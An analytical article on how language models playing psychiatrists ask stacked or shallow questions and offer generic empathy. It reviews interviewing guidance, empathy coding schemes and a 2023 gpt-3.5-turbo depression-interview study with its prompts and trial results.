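# Why a language model's default clinical conversation style can fail: superficial questions and generic empathy

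## What makes a clinical interview good?

A clinical interview is the conversation in which a doctor or therapist finds out what is troubling a patient and decides what to do about it. Psychiatry relies on it more than most of medicine does, because no scan or blood test can establish that someone is depressed. People now also have these conversations with chat models such as ChatGPT, which are language models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If someone tells a chat model to act as a psychiatrist without saying how, it responds in its default style.

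An invented exchange shows how that style's questions and sympathy can fail. A man writes that he has been feeling down and that nothing interests him any more. The reply says, "I'm sorry to hear that, I understand how you feel", then asks about changes in his sleep, appetite, energy or concentration, and about any thoughts of suicide. He writes back, "Sleep's bad, I guess." The second reply thanks him for sharing, tells him his symptoms are consistent with depression, and recommends exercise and a visit to a professional.

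Nothing in this exchange is rude, and the diagnosis may be right, but the person answered only one of the five questions and didn't answer the one about suicide. A clinician would probably have started with something like "When did this begin?" and would certainly have asked in what way the sleep was bad. One man might lie awake until four worrying about money, while another sleeps three hours and gets up full of energy, a possible sign of bipolar disorder, which needs different treatment. The second reply commits to a diagnosis before it's clear which man is writing. This is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis or advice before gathering enough information.

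### The parts of an interview

Most teachers of interviewing recommend starting with broad questions and narrowing later. In *The Initial Psychiatric Interview*, a chapter for trainees, Waldinger and Jacobson suggest opening with questions such as "What brings you to see me today?" and letting the patient lead at first. The clinician then asks specific questions about symptoms, family and medical history, and ends by asking whether they have missed anything. Perman, an experienced psychiatrist, follows much the same order in a Psychiatric Times article also titled *The Initial Psychiatric Interview* (2026), starting each topic with "Tell me about…" and then using closed questions to fill in the details.

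Some evidence favors open questions. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, a study of emergency departments, covers 55 initial questions that clinicians put to patients about self-harm. Forty-six were closed, yes-or-no questions, and after 33 of those the patient gave a minimal answer and then fell silent. The open questions drew longer answers, in which patients often expressed mixed feelings. But only nine questions were open, and clinicians may well have saved them for patients who already seemed willing to talk.

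Asking a patient several questions in one turn makes an interview worse. The teaching site PsychDB tells trainees to avoid questions like "How's your sleep, appetite, and mood?" and to ask about each separately. Waldinger and Jacobson similarly warn that rapid-fire questioning hides how the patient thinks, shuts out topics the patient might have hinted at, and keeps the clinician busy composing the next question instead of listening. The first two problems apply fully to a chat model, though the third is a human weakness that it may not share.

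A good interviewer also asks follow-up questions about the patient's last answer, usually about how long the trouble has lasted, what brought it on, or what it is like. Duration matters because the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, requires two weeks of symptoms for a depressive episode. Asking about the cause takes more care. Waldinger and Jacobson advise against questions that begin with "why", because patients often don't know the answer and can feel stupid for not knowing. They suggest "How did that come about?" instead.

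The third kind of follow-up, about what the experience is like, can change a diagnosis. In *The psychiatric interview*, Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012) describe a 27-year-old man who had two separate interviews. In the first, the interviewer read out fixed questions, including whether thoughts that were not his own had ever been put into his head. He said no. In the second, a conversation, the psychiatrist returned to his earlier remarks about having too many thoughts and asked him to say more. He said that they ran out of his control, then that some were "solemn thoughts" from elsewhere, and finally that God was sending them. The fixed questions had led to a diagnosis of major depression, while the conversation pointed towards the schizophrenia spectrum. Nordgaard and colleagues chose this single case to argue against fixed questionnaires, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but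 it illustrates their working rule that a "yes" or "no" is never enough without an example in the patient's own words.

A good interview has to cover certain topics. Nordgaard and colleagues also reject the free-style interview as unreliable, and their own interviewers have a list of items they must be able to score afterwards. For depression, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, sets out much of what such a list should include. Its guideline tells clinicians not to rely on a symptom count alone, and to establish how severe the symptoms are, how long they have lasted and how much they interfere with the person's life. Clinicians should screen for other conditions, which includes asking about any past period of elevated mood, in case the depression is part of bipolar disorder. They should always ask directly about suicidal thoughts and intent.

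The guidance is vaguest about when to stop. Perman's standard is having enough information to decide how to proceed, which may require less than a firm diagnosis. Waldinger and Jacobson allow more than one session for complicated cases and see no harm in telling a patient that the clinician is still uncertain, provided there is a plan for resolving the uncertainty. By either standard, the interview with the man who slept badly was far from finished.

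### What an acted interview looks like

Real psychiatric consultations are confidential, so researchers who want to study many of them need a substitute. *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) provides one for depression, with 1,339 dialogues in Chinese. The team first collected symptom "portraits" from 478 people, 68 of whom reported a clinic's diagnosis of depression. Paid workers then acted out consultations based on these portraits. Those playing doctors had to cover a list of 41 symptom items in everyday language, moving from mild symptoms to severe ones and offering emotional support where it seemed necessary. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists screened the results, and the team kept only about 30 per cent.

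The acting doctors also labelled their own utterances by topic. Mood and loss of interest come up early, while bodily symptoms and suicide tend to come later. A topic usually runs over several turns, as one would expect if the doctor is asking follow-up questions. The dialogues also lengthen with severity, from an average of 17.9 turns for patients with no depression to 26.0 for those with severe depression. Yao and colleagues attribute this to more in-depth questions. Some of the increase must come from the instructions, since questions ordered from mild to severe will naturally take longer with a severely ill patient, but the interviews do end at different points for different people.

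In one of the published dialogues, a final-year student says that nothing has been interesting lately. The doctor first asks about the pressure of study, then whether he has anyone to talk to, how long this has gone on, and what he was like before. When the student mentions having had a hard time since he started college, the doctor stops to ask what he means, and the student describes a long-standing sense of falling short of his classmates. The doctor screens for periods of unusual happiness, mental illness in the family and suicidal thoughts only after this exchange. One weakness is that the doctor asks about eating and sleeping in the same question, and the student answers both with "not much changed".

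Empathy accounts for 23.1 per cent of the topic labels in the dataset and is the most frequent topic at every level of severity. Depression interviews, at least as these doctors acted them, therefore involve a lot besides collecting symptoms. But the figure measures the amount of empathy and is little guide to its quality. Yao and colleagues sorted the wording into expressions of understanding, encouragement, suggestions such as "you can try", and good wishes such as "you will get well soon". Much of this would fit any patient. In the student's dialogue, the only utterance labelled as empathy is specific to him. The doctor points out that he has kept up his studies under heavy pressure and has come for help of his own accord.

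### Specific and generic empathy

"I understand your feelings" is a generic empathy phrase because it is sympathetic but would fit almost any patient. What the doctor told the student is specific because it would make no sense said to somebody else. This difference is easier to sense than to score, and researchers have defined it in different ways.

An early attempt came from face-to-face medicine. Bylund and Makoul (2002), in *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter*, introduced the Empathic Communication Coding System. A coder first finds an "empathic opportunity", a moment when the patient states an emotion, some progress or a difficulty, and then places the doctor's response on a ladder from 0 to 5:

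- **5, shared feeling or experience:** the doctor has felt the same or been through something similar.
- **4, confirmation:** the doctor conveys that the feeling or difficulty is legitimate.
- **3, acknowledgment:** the doctor takes up the central point, perhaps by restating it and asking for more.
- **2, implicit recognition:** the doctor picks up a side issue. A patient says that headaches make work difficult, and the doctor asks how the insurance business is going.
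- **1, perfunctory recognition:** an automatic "uh-huh" while the doctor does something else.
- **0, denial:** the doctor ignores or contradicts the patient.

In 100 videotaped visits to general internists, about two thirds of the 249 opportunities met with acknowledgment. Only eight got a perfunctory response.

A chat model's "I understand how you feel" doesn't really fit level 1, even though Bylund and Makoul describe that level as "scripted". They define it by divided attention, such as a doctor typing or facing away while grunting assent, which a written reply can't show. Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026) dropped the level for this reason in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, which adapts the scale to written messages between patients and primary care clinics. In their version, a brief "I'm sorry you have to deal with that" counts as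 confirmation, near the top of the scale, though they add that mental health care may need a stricter standard. Only 64 of 483 clinicians' replies in their sample reached confirmation or higher.

There is also less evidence for the order of the ladder's lower levels than for that of its upper ones. Bylund and Makoul checked their ordering against ratings by simulated patients, people playing a patient from a fixed profile, who had talked with medical students. Ratings averaged 5.77 out of 6 for shared feeling, 5.42 for confirmation and 4.40 for acknowledgment. But only one student gave a response below acknowledgment, so the order of the lower levels is based on theories of politeness and conversation.

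*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheme, EPITOME, that is more relevant to the problem. It separates three ways of communicating empathy and grades each as absent, weak or strong. The examples are all replies to a person who has written that an anxiety attack is coming on.

| Mechanism | Weak | Strong |
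|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Advice alone scores nothing, so some of the suggestions that D4's doctors labelled as empathy would drop out here.

A response can be generic and still be graded strong. "I feel really sad for you" would suit almost any unhappy person, but it counts as strong because the helper names an emotion of his or her own. Strong interpretations, in the second row, are also specific, because they show what the helper has understood, while weak ones only claim understanding. Ordinary people are fairly good at interpretation. In the roughly 10,000 exchanges from online support forums that Sharma and colleagues had annotated, strong interpretations outnumber weak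 ones by about nine to one. But emotional reactions are mostly weak, with vague reassurance about six times as common as the strong kind.

*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) draws the strictest and most recent line. Its codebook for labelling the supportive replies of chat models excludes "I understand how you feel" from empathy, along with "Everything will be okay" and a bare "What happened?". These are almost exactly the weak examples from EPITOME, which the paper cites, so the two schemes should not count as independent evidence. The boundary is also hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the coders reached 0.66 for empathy while developing the codebook, and two human annotators who later labelled a sample of replies reached only 0.30.

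"What happened?" counts as weak or worthless empathy in these two schemes, yet Waldinger and Jacobson recommend asking it instead of "why". A plain open question can therefore be good interviewing even when it is poor empathy. It seems safer to judge questions and empathy separately than to give an interviewer a single score.

### How a chat model receives its guidance

A human trainee learns all this from teachers and supervised practice, whereas a chat model has only what training left in its weights (the numbers that determine its output) and the text in front of it. It generates each reply by continuing that text, which normally begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions supplied before the conversation starts. Star and colleagues wrote a typical one for their support agent, instructing it to be "compassionate and supportive", listen actively, validate feelings and keep its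 replies concise. The prompt contains no example of a reply that does these things well, and a model could satisfy much of it with "I understand how you feel".

A developer can go further and add an in-context example, which is anything in the prompt that shows the model the desired behaviour. This does not change the model's weights, so the example guides the model only while it stays in the prompt. The fullest form is a sample exchange with a patient's words and the desired reply, such as "I can't sleep" followed by "What happens when you go to bed?" The lightest form is an instruction that only names examples of what is wanted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, used this form when they told a ChatGPT doctor to ask in-depth questions about "duration, causes and specific manifestations".

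## What went wrong when ChatGPT played the psychiatrist?

That instruction comes from the third prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote for their doctor chatbot, after psychiatrists had found fault with the first two. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Mental Health Center, released the study in May 2023 and ran its chatbots on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model is long out of date, so the results are historical, but they are still worth describing in detail because the paper prints each sentence the team added to the prompt along with the complaint it was meant to address.

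Seven psychiatrists helped set the goals. They advised keeping to depression because diagnostic standards vary so much between disorders. They agreed that a doctor chatbot should cover the key symptoms, ask follow-up ("in-depth") questions and show empathy. Empathy was partly meant to improve the diagnosis, because a patient who feels supported may say more.

### Three versions of the prompt

The first prompt, only two sentences long, told the model to play a psychiatrist and conduct a professional diagnostic conversation based on the DSM-5. It didn't explain how, so the model used its default style. Its questions followed the DSM-5, but it asked about almost all the symptoms at once, which could overwhelm a patient. It then reached a diagnosis in fewer than five turns. The acted interviews in D4 ran much longer, even with patients who had no depression.

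For the second version, Chen and colleagues added a sentence for each fault. In one, they listed eight topics the questions had to cover: mood, sleep, appetite and weight, interest in things, energy, social functioning, suicide or self-harm, and the patient's history. In the other, they told the model to ask one question at a time. The doctor now mostly followed these instructions, but it seemed indifferent to what the patient said and moved mechanically from one topic to the next. When a patient mentioned feeling down, the psychiatrists wanted the doctor to ask how long the mood had lasted before asking about another symptom. The list had made the interview resemble the fixed questionnaire that Nordgaard and colleagues argue against.

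In the third version, the team made the role "an empathetic and kind psychiatrist" and added two sentences, one instructing the model to ask in-depth questions, "such as the duration, causes and specific manifestations" of symptoms, and the other to use "various empathetic strategies, such as understanding, support and encouragement". The team judged that this version met all three goals and made no further changes.

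### Did the examples make the difference?

Chen and colleagues call the examples in the third version crucial. They write that without the examples, the chatbot tended to ask superficial questions and express empathy only with a stock phrase such as "thank you very much for your answer". They attribute this to ChatGPT's limited understanding of what "in-depth questioning" and "empathy" mean in a clinic, and suggest that examples could help it understand other specialised skills too.

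The appendix prints the complete prompt, which contains no dialogue, so these examples must be the words that follow "such as". Listing kinds like this is the lightest form of in-context example. OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* (2023), first published two months before the study, demonstrates a fuller method. To get a model to translate business jargon, the guide places invented messages before the real request, with each piece of jargon followed by a plain version. Chen and colleagues don't report trying a psychiatric version of this method.

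The evidence that the examples were crucial is weak. It comes from the team's impressions while developing the prompt, and the paper gives no count of superficial questions with and without the examples. The later trial didn't include a version that removed only the examples and kept the requests for in-depth questions and empathy, so it can't separate the effect of naming "duration, causes" from the effect of asking for in-depth questions at all. Later experiments address this problem more directly.

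The explanation is also doubtful. A model that has just read the word "duration" can ask how long something has lasted without understanding anything new about clinical interviews. The listed kinds may have worked because they made a vague instruction more specific. That would still be useful to a developer, but it would be little evidence of what the model understands.

Listing kinds of empathy in the prompt may not have helped much. In the trial, the chatbot with the full prompt kept repeating "I understand your feelings", which is about as generic as "thank you very much for your answer". The model may even have taken the listed word "understanding" literally.

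### The trial with 14 volunteers

Chen and colleagues recruited 14 volunteers aged 18 to 31 through online advertisements to serve as patients. Each first completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and the team used the result as the correct diagnosis. Four had no depression, three had mild depression, four moderate and three severe.

Each volunteer then talked to four chatbots in random order. The first used the full third prompt. The second left out only the empathy instructions, and the third left out only the list of required topics. All three ran on gpt-3.5-turbo and kept the instructions to ask one question at a time and to ask in-depth questions. The fourth chatbot was CPT, a Chinese language model trained on the D4 dialogues of Yao and colleagues.

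The volunteers rated each chatbot from 1 to 4 on four qualities. Fluency meant changing topics smoothly without repeating questions, and empathy meant understanding and comforting the patient properly. Expertise meant behaving like a real doctor and seeming professional. Engagement meant holding the patient's attention and making them want to keep talking.

The team also calculated several measures from the transcripts:

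- Questions per turn is the average number of questions in each of the doctor's turns. A high figure means many stacked questions, that is, several put to the patient at once.
- The in-depth ratio is the share of all questions that follow up an earlier answer instead of opening a topic.
- Symptom recall is the share of the topics needed for a depression diagnosis that the doctor asked about. The paper lists twelve.
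- Symptom precision is the share of the symptoms asked about that the patient really had. It is high when the doctor gets few "no" answers.
- Diagnosis accuracy is how often the doctor chose the right level of depression out of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| | Full prompt | No empathy instructions | No topic list | CPT trained on D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1–4) | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.14 |
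| Empathy (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Expertise (1–4) | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Engagement (1–4) | 2.50 | 3.21 | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| Turns per conversation | 25.64 | 24 | 22.71 | 40.93 |
| Length of doctor's turn | 56.84 | 57.13 | 53.75 | 14.36 |
| Length of patient's turn | 8.68 | 10.34 | 8.16 | 4.87 |
| In-depth ratio | 25.08% | 27.64% | 32.64% | 41.39% |
| Questions per turn | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
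| Symptom recall | 58.93% | 66.07% | 38.10% | 61.90% |
| Symptom precision | 72.40% | 71.93% | 92.24% | 49.61% |
| Diagnosis accuracy | 36.36% | 18.18% | 55.56% | not given |

Chen and colleagues almost certainly swapped two prompts in the appendix table, a mistake that could reverse the meaning of the two middle columns above. The prompt printed for the chatbot without empathy instructions contains those instructions but lacks the topic list. The prompt printed for the chatbot without a topic list contains the list but lacks the empathy instructions. The column headings above match the descriptions in the main text and elsewhere in the appendix. They also fit the results, since the chatbot described as having no topic list covered by far the fewest topics, and the one described as having no empathy instructions offered patients suggestions but no understanding or encouragement.

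### Why the full prompt disappointed

The chatbot with the full prompt had the lowest ratings for fluency, expertise and engagement, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to do best. Its engagement score of 2.50 was below even the CPT chatbot's. When the team reviewed the transcripts, they found that the full-prompt chatbot often said "I understand your feelings" several times in one conversation. They think this made it seem to be using templates without understanding the patient's problems.

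This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't fit all the ratings. The volunteers rated the full prompt 3.36 for empathy and the version without empathy instructions 3.00, so they seem to have found some value in its sympathy. The chatbot without a topic list had the same empathy instructions and scored higher than the full prompt on all four ratings. The problem may come from combining empathy instructions with a topic list. With eight topics to cover, the model has to keep acknowledging answers and changing the subject, and it can repeat the same phrase each time. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how often each version used the phrase.

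Taking the empathy instructions out of the full prompt raised engagement to 3.21, the highest of the four, and the volunteers wrote their longest replies to this version. It also had the highest symptom recall. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full prompt contained so many instructions that the model failed to ask about everything required. But the version without empathy instructions was worse at following the instruction to ask one question at a time, averaging 1.9 questions per turn against 1.6 for the full prompt.

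That rule reduced stacked questions, but none of the three ChatGPT doctors fully followed it. In one published example, the doctor asks how the patient has been sleeping and, in the same turn, whether they have trouble falling asleep, wake too early or sleep badly. This is much milder than asking about every symptom at once. Both questions also concern sleep, and PsychDB's advice to trainees is mainly aimed at questions that mix topics.

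The version without a topic list did best on fluency, empathy and expertise, and came second on engagement. Among the ChatGPT doctors, it wrote the shortest turns, asked the fewest questions per turn and had the highest in-depth ratio. Chen and colleagues think its questions were more flexible without predetermined topics, so patients felt better understood. But its symptom recall was only 38.10 per cent, meaning it covered fewer than five of the twelve topics in an average conversation.

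The volunteers couldn't tell what the chatbot had left out. Someone who doesn't know that their past episode of mania matters, for example, won't notice if the chatbot doesn't ask about it. The paper acknowledges that most patients can't judge a doctor's professional skills precisely, so its ratings focus on the patients' experience. The chatbot's 3.71 for expertise therefore measures how convincing it was.

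Symptom precision has a similar weakness. The version without a topic list scored 92.24 per cent, which Chen and colleagues count as efficient questioning. But a doctor can score highly by asking only about symptoms that the patient has already hinted at. Each "no" lowers the score, even when the question was necessary. For example, NICE says clinicians should always ask about suicidal thoughts, though many patients will answer "no".

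Symptom recall is a better guide, though it penalises the prompts that had a topic list. The team scored recall against twelve topics but listed only eight in the prompt, leaving out thinking ability, physical symptoms, self-worth and screening for other disorders. A chatbot that covered only the eight listed topics would score 66.7 per cent, almost exactly what the version without empathy instructions achieved. The incomplete list could therefore explain most of the gaps in that version's coverage.

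The CPT chatbot did best on the measures of questioning style, with the highest in-depth ratio and about one question per turn. But it came last for empathy, its transcripts contained no empathetic behaviour, and patients gave it their shortest replies. *Enhancing Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chat with Psychological State Tracking* (2024) found a similar contrast in a later case study, which used the background of a 22-year-old student with moderate depression. CPT asked direct, single questions but was rigid, while ChatGPT offered good comfort in replies that were too long and full of advice. The case study was meant to show off a new model against these two, so its examples may not be typical.

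### How much can 14 people show?

The differences in the ratings are often tiny. The version without a topic list scored 3.43 on empathy and the full prompt scored 3.36, a gap that one of the 14 volunteers could create by changing a rating by one point. The gap in engagement, between 2.50 and 3.21, is larger, at ten points across all the volunteers. But the tables in Chen and colleagues give only averages and don't show how much the volunteers disagreed, so it's hard to know whether even this gap would appear again with another 14 people.

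The published ratings also don't seem to match how they were collected. After the last conversation, the website prompted volunteers to adjust their scores so that no two chatbots had the same score on any quality. With four chatbots and a scale from 1 to 4, the whole-number scores would have to be 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. The published averages across the four chatbots are higher for every quality, including about 3.1 for fluency and 2.8 for engagement. Either many volunteers ignored the prompt or the table shows their scores from before the adjustment.

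The accuracy figures are even weaker evidence. They can't be fractions of 14, but they match 4 out of 11, 2 out of 11 and 5 out of 9, so some conversations apparently ended without a diagnosis the team could score. If so, the version without a topic list got one more patient right than the full prompt. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time. These figures can't support the claim that asking about fewer topics leads to better diagnoses.

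### What the human psychiatrists did differently

The study also involved 11 psychiatrists who had not helped design the prompts, two of them still graduate students. Each interviewed two simulated patients, which also ran on ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues used these interviews as an upper bound for the doctor chatbots. To compare the psychiatrists with the chatbots, they had ChatGPT label each sentence by topic and purpose, and three annotators corrected the labels.

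Most of the chatbots concentrated on emotion and sleep. The psychiatrists spread their questions more evenly, with somewhat more on emotion, physical symptoms and social function. They also often screened for other disorders, which the chatbots rarely did. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had ever felt the opposite way, upbeat and full of plans. Others asked whether the patient heard voices when alone, or felt anxious only around other people. Screening wasn't on the chatbots' list of topics, which makes its rarity less surprising.

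Like gpt-3.5-turbo, the newer GPT-5.5 covered some topics better than others in its interviews. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test of simulated psychiatric encounters, it scored 85.38 for covering the patient's main complaint but only 55.72 for mental status, which includes mood, thinking and perception.

In follow-up questions, the chatbots asked about duration and causes roughly as often as the psychiatrists did, but the psychiatrists asked far more about specific manifestations. This kind of question changed the diagnosis in the case that Nordgaard and colleagues describe. The prompt listed it as one of three kinds, so naming it wasn't enough to make ChatGPT ask it as often as a psychiatrist does. That seems a more serious problem for the claim about examples than anything in the ratings.

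The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients while the chatbots interviewed volunteers. Chen and colleagues had prompted one of the two simulated patients to describe its symptoms vaguely, which would lead any competent interviewer to ask for clarification. The volunteers may have been clearer.

The psychiatrists used every type of empathy that the team labelled (suggestions, understanding, and encouragement and support), but less often than the chatbots with empathy instructions. When the team asked why, the psychiatrists said that they have little time in real outpatient clinics and that talking to a chatbot is different from talking to a person. Their lower use of empathy is therefore weak evidence about how much empathy a patient needs. Their turns were also much shorter, averaging about 17 in length compared with 54 to 57 for the ChatGPT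 doctors, and their conversations had more turns (32 or 33, compared with 23 to 26).

### Copied phrases and forgotten instructions

Chen and colleagues end with an analysis of errors. The most common seems to be repetition, with the doctor opening turn after turn with "Okay, I understand". They attribute this to ChatGPT's tendency to mimic the style of earlier rounds. That is plausible, since each "I understand" the model writes becomes an in-context example of how this doctor talks, and the system prompt has only a few words about using various strategies to counteract it.

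Another error followed a typo. Asked about sleep, a patient wrote "My sleep quality is por", and ChatGPT, playing the doctor, said it understood and moved on to diet and weight. The team believes it would have asked more about sleep if the patient had spelled "poor" correctly. When they told ChatGPT to list the patient's symptoms, it left out bad sleep, which suggests that it had misread the answer. But they don't report trying the same conversation with the correct spelling, and the psychiatrists had already complained that the second version went straight to the next topic, so ChatGPT might have moved on even without the typo.

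Less often, the doctor made the error of asking about the same symptom twice. Just after one patient said they got sleepy at noon, the doctor asked whether they felt tired or drowsy during the day. In the same turn, it also asked about anxiety, depression or stress.

ChatGPT also drifted from its instructions when it played the patient. The first simulated patient was calm, polite and cooperative, and described its symptoms in language close to the DSM-5. Psychiatrists said that real patients are much less clear and often reluctant to talk, so Chen and colleagues told the second simulated patient to be vague and colloquial, to have mood swings and to resist the doctor. The effect was clear only in the first few rounds.

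To fix this, the team added a short, hidden reminder to the doctor's latest message, listing points such as "colloquial language, life experience, low mood or mood swings". They removed it from earlier messages so that old reminders didn't accumulate in the conversation. The simulated patient then kept up its style and its resistance in later rounds. The psychiatrists rated its way of expressing itself at 2.21 out of 4, up from 1.57 for the first version, and its overall realism at 2.21, up from 1.93. However, the share of reported symptoms that weren't in its profile rose slightly, from 15.07 to 18.38 per cent. These figures reflect the combined effect of the reminders and the new instructions.

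The forgetting was a known weakness of the model. OpenAI's guide warned that gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 snapshot, generally paid less attention to the system message than later models did. It said some developers kept moving that message towards the end of the conversation to stop the model's attention from drifting. The study names the model only as gpt-3.5-turbo, but it probably used this snapshot. In *Attempting to use gpt-3.5-turbo, getting gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 instead*, on OpenAI's forum, the developer tmh described requesting the model by its general name and getting that snapshot, which ignored parts of the system message.

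The paper describes no reminders for the doctor chatbots, although their conversations lasted more than 20 turns. Some of their faults, such as drifting back to two questions per turn, could therefore come from forgetting rather than a lack of clinical skill. It is probably too late to test this on the same model, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for even a later snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

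*Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation* (Lan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, again describes language models that ask all their questions in one turn and reach a diagnosis within several turns, but it cites the 2023 study for this rather than reporting a new finding. Its new system gives the doctor a "supervisor", a separate component that marks each symptom as true, false or unknown during the conversation. The supervisor also supplies the questions for the next round, so the doctor no longer has to rely on a list it read 20 turns earlier.

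## Why do symptom lists and shallow questions miss so much?

The supervisor that Lan and colleagues added to their system marks each symptom as true, false or unknown. A doctor who asks several questions at once often can't mark symptoms this way, because the patient's reply doesn't show which question it answers.

### How answers go missing

A patient who answers only the part about sleep, like the man in the first invented exchange, may have no trouble with the rest, may have forgotten it while thinking about sleep, or may not want to discuss it. If the doctor doesn't notice the gap, they will carry on as if every topic were settled. If they do notice, they can ask again, but then stacking the questions has saved no time.

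A "no" is more misleading, because it looks like a complete answer. If the doctor asks about energy, concentration and thoughts of suicide together, "not really" could apply to all three or only to the last one the patient heard. Survey designers call such questions double-barrelled and avoid them for this reason. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) present *MTDiag*, a large collection of medical cases for testing chat models. They give every symptom a flag that separates what the patient denies from what nobody has mentioned, and they consider this critical for catching a model that treats silence as a "no".

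GPT-4o, a model from 2024, seems to assume the answer is "no" on topics that never came up in an interview. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's interviews of simulated psychiatric patients with human clinicians' interviews of the same patients, checking ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as employment and alcohol use. Both sometimes gave answers on topics that had never come up, GPT-4o at a rate of 56.8 per cent and the clinicians at 27.8 per cent. All of these guesses were "no", and nearly all were correct because "no" is the usual answer on those topics. Assuming a "no" would be much more dangerous with a question about suicide.

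When a patient answers vaguely, the doctor still doesn't know what the patient means. In one transcript, GPT-4o asked whether the patient had thoughts of self-harm or felt that life wasn't worth living. The patient said "not really", then "I just get tired of everything sometimes", and added that they weren't going to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration. Its earlier question had covered two different things, so it's unclear which one "not really" referred to, and it never found out what "tired of everything" meant. A clinician who got a similar answer from the same patient spent six turns on it, asking about loss of pleasure, hopelessness and finally the means of suicide.

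It is harder to establish how much real patients leave out when questions are stacked. The evidence from human medicine that Shi and colleagues cite is about open and closed questions. In a 1987 study by Roter and Hall, doctors interviewing simulated patients obtained only around 55 per cent of the information that experts judged important. Open questions correlated more strongly with how much patients disclosed (0.72) than closed questions did (0.37). Stacked questions are often closed, so the study indirectly supports avoiding them, but it doesn't measure the harm of stacking itself.

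### Scoring two interviews with the same patient

An invented patient shows how the measures used by Chen and colleagues can diverge. A man tells the doctor only that he hasn't been himself. He has seven problems: his mood is low, nothing interests him, he sleeps badly, he has no energy, he quarrels with his wife, he sometimes thinks about suicide, and in the spring he had a spell of sleeping three hours a night and feeling wonderful. The spell in the spring suggests bipolar disorder. His appetite, concentration, self-worth and physical health are normal, and he has never had psychiatric treatment. The seven problems and these five other findings are the twelve topics used to score recall.

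In the list interview, the doctor takes four turns, first asking about mood, interest and sleep. The man says, "Sleep's bad, I guess." When the doctor asks about appetite, energy and concentration, the man says, "Not really." He gives much the same answer about self-worth, aches and pains, and trouble with other people. Finally, the doctor asks about thoughts of suicide and past treatment, and he says, "No, nothing like that."

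In the follow-up interview, the doctor also takes four turns but asks one question in each. The man says he has been sleeping badly. When the doctor asks in what way, he says he gets about three hours. The doctor asks how he feels the next day, and he says he's exhausted, which is odd, because in the spring he slept that little and felt fantastic. The doctor asks what he was like in the spring. He says he hardly sat down, and that he bought a boat he couldn't afford.

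| | List interview | Follow-up interview |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per turn | 11 ÷ 4 = 2.75 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| In-depth ratio | 0 of 11 = 0% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| Symptom recall | 11 of 12 = 92% | 3 of 12 = 25% |
| Symptom precision | 6 of 11 = 55% | 3 of 3 = 100% |
| Problems revealed | 1 of 7 = 14% | 3 of 7 = 43% |

Symptom recall counts the topics a doctor asks about, whatever the patient replies. By that measure the list interview was almost complete, missing only the screening for other disorders, even though the doctor learned about only one of the man's seven problems. The follow-up doctor asked about three topics (sleep, energy and past elevated mood) and learned something about each.

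The follow-up interview also falls short. It revealed the spell in the spring, which could change the treatment, but the doctor doesn't yet know about the man's low mood or suicidal thoughts. The doctor who used the list doesn't know about the suicidal thoughts either, and may be worse off because the transcript now contains a "no".

Chouayfati and colleagues define precision differently, as the share of the symptoms asked about that belong to the disease, whether or not the patient has them. This removes the penalty for asking a necessary question and getting a "no". But their recall is still based on what the examiner asked about, so working through a symptom list could also inflate it.

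MTDiag illustrates poorly targeted questioning with two constructed dialogues about a patient with a three-week headache. One examiner asks about scalp tenderness, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and correctly diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The other asks about stress, screen time, drinking enough water and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The second examiner asked plenty of questions, but none that could have proved the initial guess wrong. Chouayfati and colleagues haven't yet tested any models on the dataset, so MTDiag offers ways to measure questioning but no findings about how well models question patients.

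### What a reticent patient changes

The list interview failed partly because the man said so little. If he had answered all 11 questions fully, the interview would have revealed six of his seven problems in the same four turns. A fixed list may therefore work well with a talkative patient and badly with a terse one.

Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, found this pattern in 300 simulated interviews. Each interviewer had up to 20 questions to establish ten facts about a patient. One followed a form in a sensible clinical order, asking about each topic once. Another used GPT-4o to choose each question from a clinician-written set, based on the conversation so far. The form established 84.8 per cent of the facts and GPT-4o established 95.4 per cent. With forthcoming patients the form did almost as well, at 92 to 93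 per cent. With patients who were both guarded and terse, the form established 59.5 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for GPT-4o.

Nearly all the errors occurred because the interviewer failed to draw out a fact, rather than because the patient was misunderstood. When the scoring model found an answer in the transcript, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time, even for interviews made up of random questions.

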